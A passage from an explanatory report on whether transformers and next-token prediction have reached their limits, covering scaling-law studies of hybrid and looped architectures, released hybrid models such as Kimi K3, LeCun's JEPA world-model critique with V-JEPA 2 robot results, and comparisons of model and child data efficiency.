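Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's saving in training text grows with model size, from a factor of 1.3 at one billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. That projection holds the target loss fixed, and under their formula such a saving levels off as models grow, so it isn't evidence of a better scaling exponent. At $10^{22}$ operations, they project that the hybrid's loss is 0.042 lower, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The matched 7B runs are better evidence for the hybrid than the curves.

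The advantage may also depend on how much text a model trains on. *Complex KDA* (2026) reports that recurrent and hybrid models lose some of their lead over the transformer when small models train on far more text than is compute-optimal, though the fitted exponents do not clearly show this decline. Since developers often train small models this way to make them cheap to run, the saving in practice could be smaller than a compute-optimal comparison implies.

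### Why better layers might change only the coefficient

Merrill and colleagues extend the quantization model, a 2023 theory of scaling laws, to explain why a layer that can track state should help with ordinary text. Under the theory's assumptions, text is a mixture of many separate tasks, and the $k$-th most common task accounts for a share of tokens proportional to $k^{-(a+1)}$. A language model is assumed to learn a task once it has seen $T$ examples of it. After $D$ tokens, it has learned roughly the $(D/T)^{1/(a+1)}$ most common tasks. The unlearned tasks account for a share of tokens that falls as $(T/D)^{a/(a+1)}$, and the part of the loss above the floor falls at the same rate.

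The exponent $a/(a+1)$ depends only on how common the tasks are in the data, while the architecture affects $T$. The network may learn a task from a few examples if a layer can carry it out exactly; otherwise it has to build up a table of common cases, which takes more examples. A more capable layer therefore lowers the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent. In a variant of the theory where some tasks stay partly unlearned however long training lasts, a more capable layer also lowers the floor, but the experiments show no clear sign of this.

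One of their own experiments casts doubt on the explanation. Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues is much worse at tracking state than the full version, yet it improved with scale almost as well, so some other property of the layer may be responsible for the saving. Hybrids built with Mamba2, which in theory is as limited as a transformer, give the explanation some support, because they fell behind the transformer at one billion parameters.

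The same experiments show how easily results from small models can mislead. Below 200 million parameters, hybrids with seven recurrent layers for every attention layer did better than, or about as well as, those with three. From 600 million parameters upwards, those with three did better. A team that tested only small models might have used too few attention layers.

### Transformers that grow during training

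Chen and colleagues at New York University and the company Q Labs report that changes to a transformer can improve its scaling exponent. They divide the network into an opening block, a core and a closing block, and vary how many times each token passes through the core. Every pass uses the same parameters in a looped transformer, while each pass has its own in the "untied" version.

Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running total. As the total grows, a later layer's contribution becomes a smaller share of it, so deep layers may do little. The first change, a boundary operator, rescales the total between passes and adds back the output of the opening block. The second change, growth, starts training with two passes through the core, then copies the trained core to make four passes between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. The idea is that a network learns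 simple patterns first and doesn't need its full depth for them.

They tuned each design separately and trained it at several budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. The table gives compute multipliers over a standard transformer.

| Change | At $10^{18}$ | At $10^{20}$ |
|---|---|---|
| More layers, narrower network | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two untied passes | 1.19 | 1.34 |
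| The same, growing from two passes to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The first row indicates an improved coefficient, and the rising figures in the other rows indicate improved exponents. Sharing parameters between passes made a growing network worse by a factor of about 1.15 at both ends of the range, so it affects only the coefficient.

To check the trend, they trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters at $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was slightly better than forecast. On the fitted curves, its advantage over a standard transformer is 1.8 times at this budget and 2.7 times at $10^{25}$ operations. The 1.55 figure was measured, but these two are extrapolated, because nobody trained a standard transformer at either budget. The large model also matched a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters on a set of benchmarks, using about a twentieth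 of the compute. By their fits, the new design accounts for only a factor of about three at that level of performance, so most of the saving must come from better data and other advances since 2020.

Even if the exponent is better, the practical effect is modest. In these projections, the compute advantage grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate it would not reach tenfold until budgets passed $10^{37}$ operations, about a hundred billion times the $10^{26}$ that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. No company would have to abandon the standard design soon because of this exponent alone, though a saving of 2.7 times on a very expensive run would be worthwhile.

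### Looped transformers

Studies of looping disagree, largely because they hold different things equal. Passing a token through the same layers twice uses as much compute as passing it through twice as many layers, so a looped model that beats an ordinary one with the same number of parameters may simply have used more compute. *SMELT* describes one study of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) transformers that held the compute per token fixed and found that $r$ passes through a block are equivalent to only $r^{0.46}$ separate blocks. Two passes are then equivalent to about 1.4 separate blocks but use as much compute as two, so the looped model does worse than an ordinary one with the same compute per token.

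*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups, avoids this penalty with mixture-of-experts models. The looped version runs the middle half of its layers twice and uses a narrower network to offset the extra compute. Adding experts restores the lost parameters and adds little compute. The looped and non-looped designs then match closely in compute per token, total parameters and the memory they need for long texts. Across models of up to 54 billion parameters, the compute exponent was 0.250 for the looped design and 0.237 for the non-looped one. The looped design saved 7% to 10% of the compute at $10^{20}$ operations and 15% to 18% at $10^{21}$.

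Those figures correspond to multipliers of at most 1.22. The projected saving at $10^{22}$ is 20% to 24%, but the interval extends to zero for two of the three kinds of model tested. The fit also gives the looped design a loss floor 0.005 nats higher. *SMELT* reasonably treats that difference as noise, but if it were real, the ordinary design would do better at very large compute budgets.

Looping seems to help more with reasoning than with loss. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) at Meta trained looped models on trillions of tokens. These matched ordinary models about twice their size on reasoning benchmarks, for the same training compute. Looping may also become more useful as text runs short. When the New York University and Q Labs team trained models ten times over on the same 100 million tokens, the best number of passes through the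 looped layers rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest. Models with more passes matched the best loss of the larger ordinary models with 2.2 times less compute, probably because a model with fewer parameters memorises less of the repeated text.

### The argument that exponents are fixed

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that today's language models all share the same exponents, and that data and architecture change only the coefficients. Their formula splits the loss into three penalties and a floor $L_0$:

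$$L = L_0 + c_D\,D^{-1/3} + c_m\,m^{-1} + c_\ell\,\ell^{-1}$$

Here $m$ is the network's width and $\ell$ is its number of layers. The first penalty is for limited training. As a model's predictions become confident, the softmax function weakens the learning signal, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. The second penalty arises because a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another, though they interfere less in a wider network. The third is based on evidence that many layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out as layers are added.

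The compute exponent follows from these penalties. A model of width $m$ and depth $\ell$ has about $N = 12m^2\ell$ parameters, so doubling both width and depth multiplies $N$ by eight and halves the last two penalties. The loss above the floor therefore falls as $N^{-1/3}$. Since the best $N$ and $D$ each grow with the square root of compute, the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-1/6}$, and halving it takes 64 times the compute. Liu and Gore expect looping and mixture of experts to change only the coefficients, as long as the three mechanisms stay the same.

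They find good agreement with published results for three families of models, including Chinchilla. But this is a position paper, and they call the idea a hypothesis that needs more tests. A good fit with the exponents held fixed is also weak evidence that the exponents really are fixed, although they report that fits with free exponents work well too.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) ask whether power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, as the quantization model assumes. They trained small transformers to predict a random walk on a network of about 8,000 points. The links were placed at random, and the walk was equally likely to follow any link from a point. The loss still fell as a power law, even though nothing in the data follows one. This agrees with Liu and Gore that the power law need not come from the data, and it removes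 one reason to believe the quantization model's explanation of why hybrids do better.

A second experiment is less consistent with the idea that exponents are fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues made artificial languages of increasing complexity. When each word depended only on the one before, the exponent for model size was about 0.98. It fell to 0.55 for text generated by a one-layer transformer and 0.50 for text from a two-layer one, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. For real text, the exponent for model size was about 0.35 under the standard way of setting a network's initial parameters and learning rates, and about 0.5 under a newer one. The last result is preliminary, but it suggests that changing the training recipe can change an exponent even when the architecture stays the same.

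Liu and Gore could reply that exponents depend on the data early in training, while predictions are still uncertain, and settle at their universal values later. The experiments with artificial languages used very small models, which may never have reached the later stage.

### What could reconcile the results

Exponents are hard to measure. The table gives compute exponents for transformers, some calculated here from published values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The last column is the extra compute needed to halve the loss above the floor.

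| Fit | $\gamma$ | Compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700× |
| Merrill and colleagues | 0.115 | 400× |
| Theory of Liu and Gore | 0.167 | 64× |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 0.178 | 49× |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers | 0.212 | 26× |
| *SMELT*, without looping | 0.237 | 19× |

These studies used different data, tokens and fitting methods, and the highest figure is for mixture-of-experts models. Their figures differ more than twofold, whereas the improvement from looping in *SMELT* is about 5%. Only comparisons within a single study can detect an effect that small, and even those depend on how the curve is fitted. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the floor can halve an estimated exponent. They also find that the standard formula fits the Chinchilla data much less closely than separate curves for each model size do. The data exponents of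 those separate curves range from about 0.3 to 0.6.

Imprecise measurement may therefore explain part of the disagreement. The Olmo Hybrid study found no difference in exponents, but its intervals are too wide to rule out a 5% difference. Tuning can also create or hide a difference. When Chen and colleagues used the standard transformer's settings to train the model with the boundary operator, the improvement in its exponent disappeared. They also estimated the floor from the standard transformer and assumed it was the same for every other design, so an error in that estimate could be mistaken for a change in exponent.

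The studies also changed different parts of the network. Olmo Hybrid changes how information moves between tokens, while the boundary operator and growth change how well a network uses its depth. In Liu and Gore's theory, the depth penalty falls slowly because layers average out one another's errors. They calculate that if layers instead carried out successive steps of a smooth process, the penalty would fall as $1/\ell^3$. A design that made layers build on one another could therefore have a better exponent without contradicting the theory. When Chen and colleagues enlarged their models only in width, the boundary operator improved the coefficient but no longer the exponent, which fits this explanation. No one has yet directly tested whether growth changes how layers divide the computation.

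The evidence for a changed exponent is strongest for the move from LSTMs to transformers, where the gap was large, and much weaker for the small changes reported in 2026. For hybrids, the evidence better supports a fixed compute saving, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.9-fold to sixfold, so a factor of 1.8 equals four to eleven months of ordinary progress. A company that ignored hybrids would fall behind by that much, which is a good reason to adopt them but not a sign that transformers are a dead end.

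### Released hybrid models

Developers have been releasing hybrids since at least 2024. Merrill and colleagues list Samba, Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 among the earlier ones. The largest so far come from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes it as essentially a scaled-up version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear. K3 combines Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent layer despite its name, with a compressed form of full attention. In November, Moonshot released the parameters of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The People's Daily report *国产大模型引领全球开源生态（大数据观察·智能经济新形态）* (王, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world.

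Other Chinese developers have made similar choices. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3-Flash appears to use Kimi's type of layer in 34 of its 45 layers and to borrow from DeepSeek's designs. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of the design for its Qwen4 models, mixes Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, which reads only selected earlier tokens. A summary on a Korean forum, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), reports that the base model beat Alibaba's previous flagship on eight of 14 benchmarks with about a ninth of the training compute. That saving is much larger than any controlled study attributes to hybrid layers. Alibaba also changed the connections between layers, how the model encodes tokens and how training adjusts its parameters, so the ninefold figure doesn't measure the effect of the hybrid design alone.

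Adoption on this scale shows that hybrids work in very large models. It is weaker evidence about scaling exponents, because developers have another reason to use hybrids. Raschka sees most of Kimi K3's components as ways to make the model cheaper to run, and recurrent layers use much less memory on long texts. A company could reasonably choose a hybrid for those savings even if the hybrid learned no faster than a transformer.

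All of these models keep some attention layers, and like many transformers, they use mixture-of-experts layers and are trained by next-token prediction. Developers can also convert a finished transformer into a hybrid. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to keep full attention in a chosen set of layers, replace it with linear attention (a recurrent layer) in the others, and then train the model further to recover its performance. Because developers can make this change to an existing model, it is closer to an extension of the transformer than a replacement for it.

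If "transformer" means only the 2017 design, with attention in every layer, then a successor is already replacing it, since three-quarters of the attention layers are gone. But that successor would not satisfy a critic of next-token prediction such as LeCun.

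## The objection that predicting words is the wrong training task

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed an alternative to next-token prediction, a system that plans its actions with a dynamics model. In his lecture slides *World Models* (2026), he still presents this as the long-term plan and advises anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models.

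He accepts that these models can write code, pass the bar exam and win mathematics competitions, but he objects that no machine can clear a dinner table as a ten-year-old can, or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He argues that text contains too little of the physical world, and that images and sensor readings contain too much detail for a model to predict them the way it predicts words. He has also argued that a system accumulates errors when it writes one token at a time.

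### How much of the world is in text

LeCun puts the training text of a large language model at about 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or $0.9 \times 10^{14}$ bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to finish it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun assumes that the optic nerves have two million fibres, each carrying about one byte a second:

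$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

By this estimate, the child's eyes have delivered slightly more data than the model's entire training text. But the estimate counts bytes rather than information, and what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next, while a page of a physics textbook can condense years of observation. A large amount of video is also not enough by itself. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the kind LeCun favours on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the child's waking hours, but the robots it controls manage only short, simple movements.

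The comparison does show that a developer who runs out of text has another huge source of data. LeCun's second argument is that the obvious way to use it, cutting video into tokens and training the same kind of predictor on them, doesn't work well.

### Why video is harder to predict than text

A language model can handle uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview by Google's James Manyika, LeCun says that nobody can produce a useful distribution over all possible video frames. Even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 brightness values. If each can take 256 levels, there are more than $10^{473{,}000}$ possible images.

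Early video predictors instead produced a single, blurry image. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the image with the lowest average squared error is the mean of the two outcomes, which shows a faint ball on each side.

The number of possible images doesn't by itself rule out predicting them. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and language models handle this by predicting one token at a time. A video model can do the same with small patches of an image. Diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps, produce one sharp possible future instead of a blurred average. LeCun replies in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) that video generators avoid the problem by inventing plausible details.

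The argument is more convincing as a claim about efficiency. A model that must predict every pixel has to use much of its computation on details such as the position of each blade of grass, to use an example from Assran and colleagues. Branwen calculated that deep understanding lowers the loss on text only slightly, and it probably accounts for an even smaller share of the loss on video, because so much of the data is texture and noise. Learning physics from pixels may therefore take far more computation than it should, but that doesn't make it impossible.

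LeCun's own experience is a reason for caution when judging what prediction can achieve. He worked on video prediction for at least ten years, hoping it would teach a network how the world works, and was surprised when a simple form of the same idea succeeded with text.

### Do errors accumulate?

In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that a language model's answers must go wrong as they get longer. If each step has an independent chance $e$ of a mistake that ruins the answer, the chance of completing $n$ steps correctly is

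$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model completes 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time, since $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. It completes 10,000 steps without an error about once in 22,000 attempts.

Even if the formula's assumptions hold, it sets no fixed limit on the length of task a model can handle. The chance of success falls to one half after about $0.69/e$ steps, or 693 in this example, so halving the error rate doubles that number.

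The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose a model makes no errors on nine tasks out of ten and has a 1% error rate per step on the tenth. Its average error rate is 0.1% per step, but it completes about 90% of 1,000-step tasks, compared with 37% if every task had that average rate.

A model can also correct its mistakes. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and, after an error, a 5% chance of noticing and repairing it at each later step. The share of time it spends off track then levels off at $0.001/(0.001+0.05)$, or about 2%. Mistakes that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, still accumulate. If one error in ten is of this kind, the rate is 0.01% per step, and the chance of avoiding them all is 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000.

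The Riemann proof rules out the strict version of the argument. If each of its 17 million lines had had an independent 0.1% chance of containing an error that could not be corrected, the odds of a correct proof would have been less than one in $10^{7{,}000}$. Lean rejects a faulty step, so a model working with it can find the error and try again.

Freelance projects rarely come with such a checker, so they better test whether agents can keep errors under control without one. If every failure on the Remote Labor Index came from an independent, permanent error, the rise in the best score from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean that the average number of such errors per project fell from $-\ln 0.025 \approx 3.7$ to $-\ln 0.413 \approx 0.9$ in thirteen months. Some projects surely fail for other reasons, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that even LeCun's formula allows rapid progress.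 The best agent still fails on more than half of the projects. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from the AI news site Transformer, describes leading models as improving at long, multi-step tasks but often unreliable on them. Accumulating errors are therefore a real engineering problem, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as a built-in limit of language models.

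### How a JEPA learns

Because a JEPA predicts representations, it can leave out details that nobody could predict. V-JEPA 2, which Assran and colleagues built at Meta, learns from video in these steps:

1. Software divides a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into representations, which are lists of numbers.
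3. A second encoder does the same for the complete clip.
4. A predictor takes the first encoder's output and the positions of the hidden blocks, and estimates the second encoder's representations of those blocks.
5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to bring the estimate closer to the target.

If $x$ is the clip with blocks hidden and $y$ is the complete clip, training minimises

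$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

Here $E$ and $\bar{E}$ are the two encoders, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta$ marks the positions of the hidden blocks. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers, over the hidden blocks only. The loss does not require the network to reproduce any pixels.

But the model can minimize the loss without learning anything useful. If both encoders output only zeros for every video, the predictor can also output zeros, and the error is zero. Researchers call this collapse, and they have several ways to prevent it.

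V-JEPA 2 uses distillation. The second encoder's parameters are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's past parameters, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the error. The two encoders therefore can't easily move together towards a constant output. This works in practice, but *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theory behind it is poorly understood, because the procedure doesn't in general minimise any well-defined quantity.

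Another approach is to freeze a pretrained encoder so that it cannot collapse, but the model can then represent only what that encoder captures.

A third group of methods adds a penalty for representations that carry too little information. LeWorldModel uses one called SIGReg, which encourages the representations of different images to spread out evenly in all directions, like a bell curve in many dimensions. Testing this directly is hard, so SIGReg projects the representations onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each direction form an ordinary bell curve. A collapsed encoder would put every image at the same point, which is nothing like a bell curve, and would incur a large penalty. The whole training loss is

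$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

where $z_{t+1}$ is the representation of the next frame, $\hat{z}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of it, $Z$ is a batch of representations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. LeWorldModel uses the same encoder for current and future frames, and needs no slowly updated copy.

JEPA does not remove all uncertainty. If it matters whether the ball rolls left or right, the encoder should keep that information, and a predictor that gives only one answer will again predict something between the two. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a variational JEPA that predicts a range of outcomes, but researchers have so far studied it only in theory and on toy problems. The survey also cites a probing study that supports LeCun on another point. The study found that video representations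 become useful for choosing actions because the model learns to predict, not because it learns to reconstruct its input.

### Planning with a learned model

V-JEPA 2 can fill in missing parts of a video, but this alone isn't enough to predict what will happen if a robot moves its arm. Assran and colleagues therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of the arm's movements. The predictor estimates the next frame's representation from the current one and an action.

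A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The system encodes the photograph and the current camera image, then uses the predictor to test random actions. It measures how far each predicted representation is from that of the goal, keeps the closest candidates and draws new ones similar to them. After ten rounds of 800 candidates, the robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new camera image and plans again. Planning each action takes 16 seconds.

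LeCun regards this search as the main thing language models lack. In the interview he says that a pure language model simply produces its answer, and that systems that generate many answers and pick the best use only a primitive form of search. He also says that such systems are no longer pure language models, so his criticism is less damaging to current systems than it sounds. If next-token prediction teaches a model some dynamics, as Zhu argues, a reasoning model can compare options in its chain of thought. However, it compares them in words, and LeCun wants the search to take place in an abstract representation.

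Errors accumulate in JEPA planning too. When the predictor predicts several steps ahead, it takes its own previous prediction as input, and Assran and colleagues report that accuracy falls as the sequence gets longer. Maes and colleagues limit the damage by having the agent carry out only the first few planned actions before it observes the world again. The reply to LeCun's argument about language models relies on the same remedy, using feedback from the world to correct the system's errors.

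### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, which learned to imitate recorded robot movements, and with Cosmos, a model from Nvidia that generates video. The table gives success rates. The comparison with Octo used ten trials per task in each laboratory, and the last two columns come from one laboratory.

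| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Octo had first trained on more than a million robot recordings, while V-JEPA 2-AC used about 23,000, so learning from ordinary video seems to have greatly reduced the need for robot data. The comparison with Cosmos supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful. Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action from a tenth as many candidates as V-JEPA 2-AC, or about 150 times as long per candidate. Searching fewer candidates could partly explain its lower success rates.

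These are small tests of easy tasks. Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. The system planned only one action ahead, and it needed two extra photographs of intermediate stages to pick up and place an object. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

V-JEPA 2 also gives scaling some support. Assran and colleagues increased the training set from 2 million to 22 million videos and images, enlarged the encoder from 300 million to one billion parameters, extended training, and used longer, higher-resolution clips. Average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose by 4 points, to 88.2%. The model was also better than earlier systems at predicting what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over types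 of action, compared with 27.6% for an earlier system that used a language model with 8 billion parameters.

### The layers inside a JEPA

V-JEPA 2's encoder and predictor are both vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image or video. The predictor added for robot control is another transformer, with 24 layers and about 300 million parameters. LeWorldModel also uses transformers for its encoder and predictor.

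LeCun's objection therefore concerns the training task and the data, not attention. If JEPA succeeded, it would show that developers had trained transformers to predict the wrong thing, but it would give them no reason to abandon the architecture. People who cite LeCun as evidence that the transformer is a dead end misread him.

### JEPA results from 2026

LeWorldModel is notable mainly for being small and simple. It has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, using recorded images and actions without rewards. In Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into a target position, its success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's, the closest earlier method. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which relies on a large, fixed image encoder. Its prediction error also rose on physically implausible events, so it had learned some regularities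 of how objects behave. However, all its tasks were simulated and much simpler than tasks in a kitchen.

For longer tasks, LeCun proposes stacking several JEPAs in a hierarchy. Someone who wants to travel from New York to Paris first plans to reach an airport, then to find a taxi to get there, and then to walk down to the street to find one. Each level sets a goal for the one below and ignores details it can't foresee. According to French Tech Journal (2026), a three-level system described in a paper released on October 5 raised success in Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze for a four-legged robot, from 18% to 73%. That is a large gain on the kind of long task where V-JEPA 2 was weak, but it is one result in simulation.

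Other researchers have combined JEPA with vision-language-action models, which usually start from a model trained on images and text and learn to output robot movements. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) reports that adding V-JEPA 2's representations to such a model raised its success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and by 6.7% on a variant called LIBERO-plus. On a real robot, the combined system beat the ordinary one with a fifth as many demonstrations.

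*VLA-JEPA* (2026) reports closer results against π0.5, a leading robot model of this type. Both picked up a banana in about half of ten trials. In another task, π0.5 hit a shelf while reaching for a peach. VLA-JEPA's approach to the peach was more promising, but it also failed. After a missed grasp, π0.5 didn't try again, because its robot data contained no second attempts. VLA-JEPA had also trained on videos of people, who often try again. These results suggest that JEPA training adds something useful to systems developed from language models. They give little support to LeCun's statement, quoted by French Tech Journal, that language models are "completely useless" for video and other real signals.

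### Simulators that generate video

Unlike JEPA, the best-known world models generate the images themselves. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in. Transformer reports that a scene lasts only a few minutes and allows little beyond simple actions such as walking and jumping. It also quotes a warning from World Labs, a startup founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, that such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is."

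World Labs is nevertheless extending this approach. Its *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model that works with text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes. The model can generate up to a minute of video and reconstruct a real place from a few photographs. Atlas is also a transformer, and the company says it improves with more training computation and expects this to continue.

Li and LeCun want different things from a world model. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2026), Li describes one as learning how light falls on a surface, how a garden looks from a new angle and how objects respond to force. LeCun wants a model that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", and he says in his slides that a world model should not be a simulator or a video generator. Films and games need the detailed appearance of a scene, but a robot picking up a cup would waste work modelling most of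 it, as the test with Cosmos suggests. A simulator can still help a robot indirectly, by giving it a place to practise before it acts in the real world.

### What AMI Labs has published

Dina reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1 billion in seed funding. The company promises to work with other researchers through open publications and open-source software, but its public record is still short. LeCun's slides credit I-JEPA, V-JEPA and other methods to members of the company's team, but much of that work, including V-JEPA 2, came from Meta. Maes and colleagues list universities and a Samsung laboratory as their affiliations, not AMI.

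French Tech Journal's tracker of the company lists the hierarchical JEPA paper of October 2026, which came with code. The company has not said what it will sell. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

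## The objection that models do not learn from experience after training

Critics who say that language models do not learn from experience may mean that models need far more data than people do, that their parameters stay fixed after training, or that they learn from human records rather than from the results of their own actions. Solving one of these problems need not solve the others. A model that updated its parameters after every conversation could still need thousands of examples of each new fact, and developers could still fix the parameters of a model that had learned everything by trial and error.

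### How much more data models need

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, depending on how much the people around them talk. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens come to about 11.6 trillion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. The table shows that figure divided by Frank's estimates.

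| Person | Words so far | Kimi K2's text, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 1,900,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 190,000 |
| 20-year-old who heard little speech and doesn't read | 30 million | 390,000 |
| 20-year-old who heard a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 29,000 |

These ratios overstate the difference in learning ability, because the model also learns many human and programming languages, and more law and chemistry than any 20-year-old knows. But this breadth can't explain the whole gap. Frank points out that even a child who hears very little speech can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while language models trained on about as much text as a human encounters could at best produce incoherent continuations and could not learn a new task from a prompt.

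The gap also appears outside language. Transformer notes that a learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours for a licence, which is perhaps 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. The comparison is loose, since Waymo's cars could already drive competently before they reached that total. But the need for so much data seems to be a weakness of current deep learning in general, not just of next-token prediction.

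### What children start with

One reply is that evolution did much of a child's learning in advance. Some psychologists think infants are born with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events. On this view, pretraining has to replace both evolution and childhood, so it's fairer to compare a child learning a new game with a pretrained model learning one from its prompt.

The size of the genome limits this reply. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which at two bits each hold roughly 750 megabytes. Kimi K2's trillion parameters would fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each, more than a thousand times as much. Evolution can't have passed on anything like a trained network of that size, but it could have passed on compact instructions for growing a brain that learns well. This partly supports the critics, because it suggests that a much more efficient way of learning exists, although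 it took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

Frank's other two explanations are that children learn through all their senses and that they take part in conversations instead of just reading them. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* also attributes children's advantage to how they learn rather than how much information they receive. The evidence that sight explains this advantage is weak so far. Children born blind learn to talk, and The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that researchers have struggled to train models efficiently on vision and language together.

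BabyLM is a contest, running since 2023, to train the best language model on at most 10 or 100 million words. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. However, the contest relies heavily on tests of grammar, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains. A network therefore seems able to learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but the contest doesn't show that this is enough for general reasoning.

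As long as the data exist, a developer can make up for inefficient learning by spending more on training. The developer has to train a model only once and can then copy it, an advantage over raising children that Sutton himself calls "a huge savings". The inefficiency matters more when examples are scarce, as they are in a new scientific field or for one customer's habits.

### What context can and cannot replace

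A model with fixed parameters can still use the text in its context. It can copy a house style from three examples, change its plan after a failed test or read its own notes from last week. In *Richard Sutton*, a conversation from September 2025, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel points to chains of thought in which a model abandons a failing approach to a mathematics problem and tries another. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* adds that a whole system can learn continually even if the language model inside it never changes.

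Context has a limited size, though. An employee who hears and reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 10 million tokens in a working year. Each attention layer in Olmo Hybrid uses half a gibibyte of memory to hold about 32,000 tokens, so it would use about 160 gigabytes to hold a year's experience. Agents instead write summaries and search old files. A summary loses whatever its writer thought unimportant, and an agent may not search for something it doesn't know is relevant.

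Notes also record facts better than skills. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Javed describes people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, which no page of instructions could teach them. Sutton argues that a language model forms its concepts while its parameters are changing, so freezing the parameters ends the process that produced its most important knowledge. A frozen model can still combine its existing concepts in new ways in context, but it isn't clear how far that can take it in a subject that requires concepts it lacks.

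### Updating a model during use

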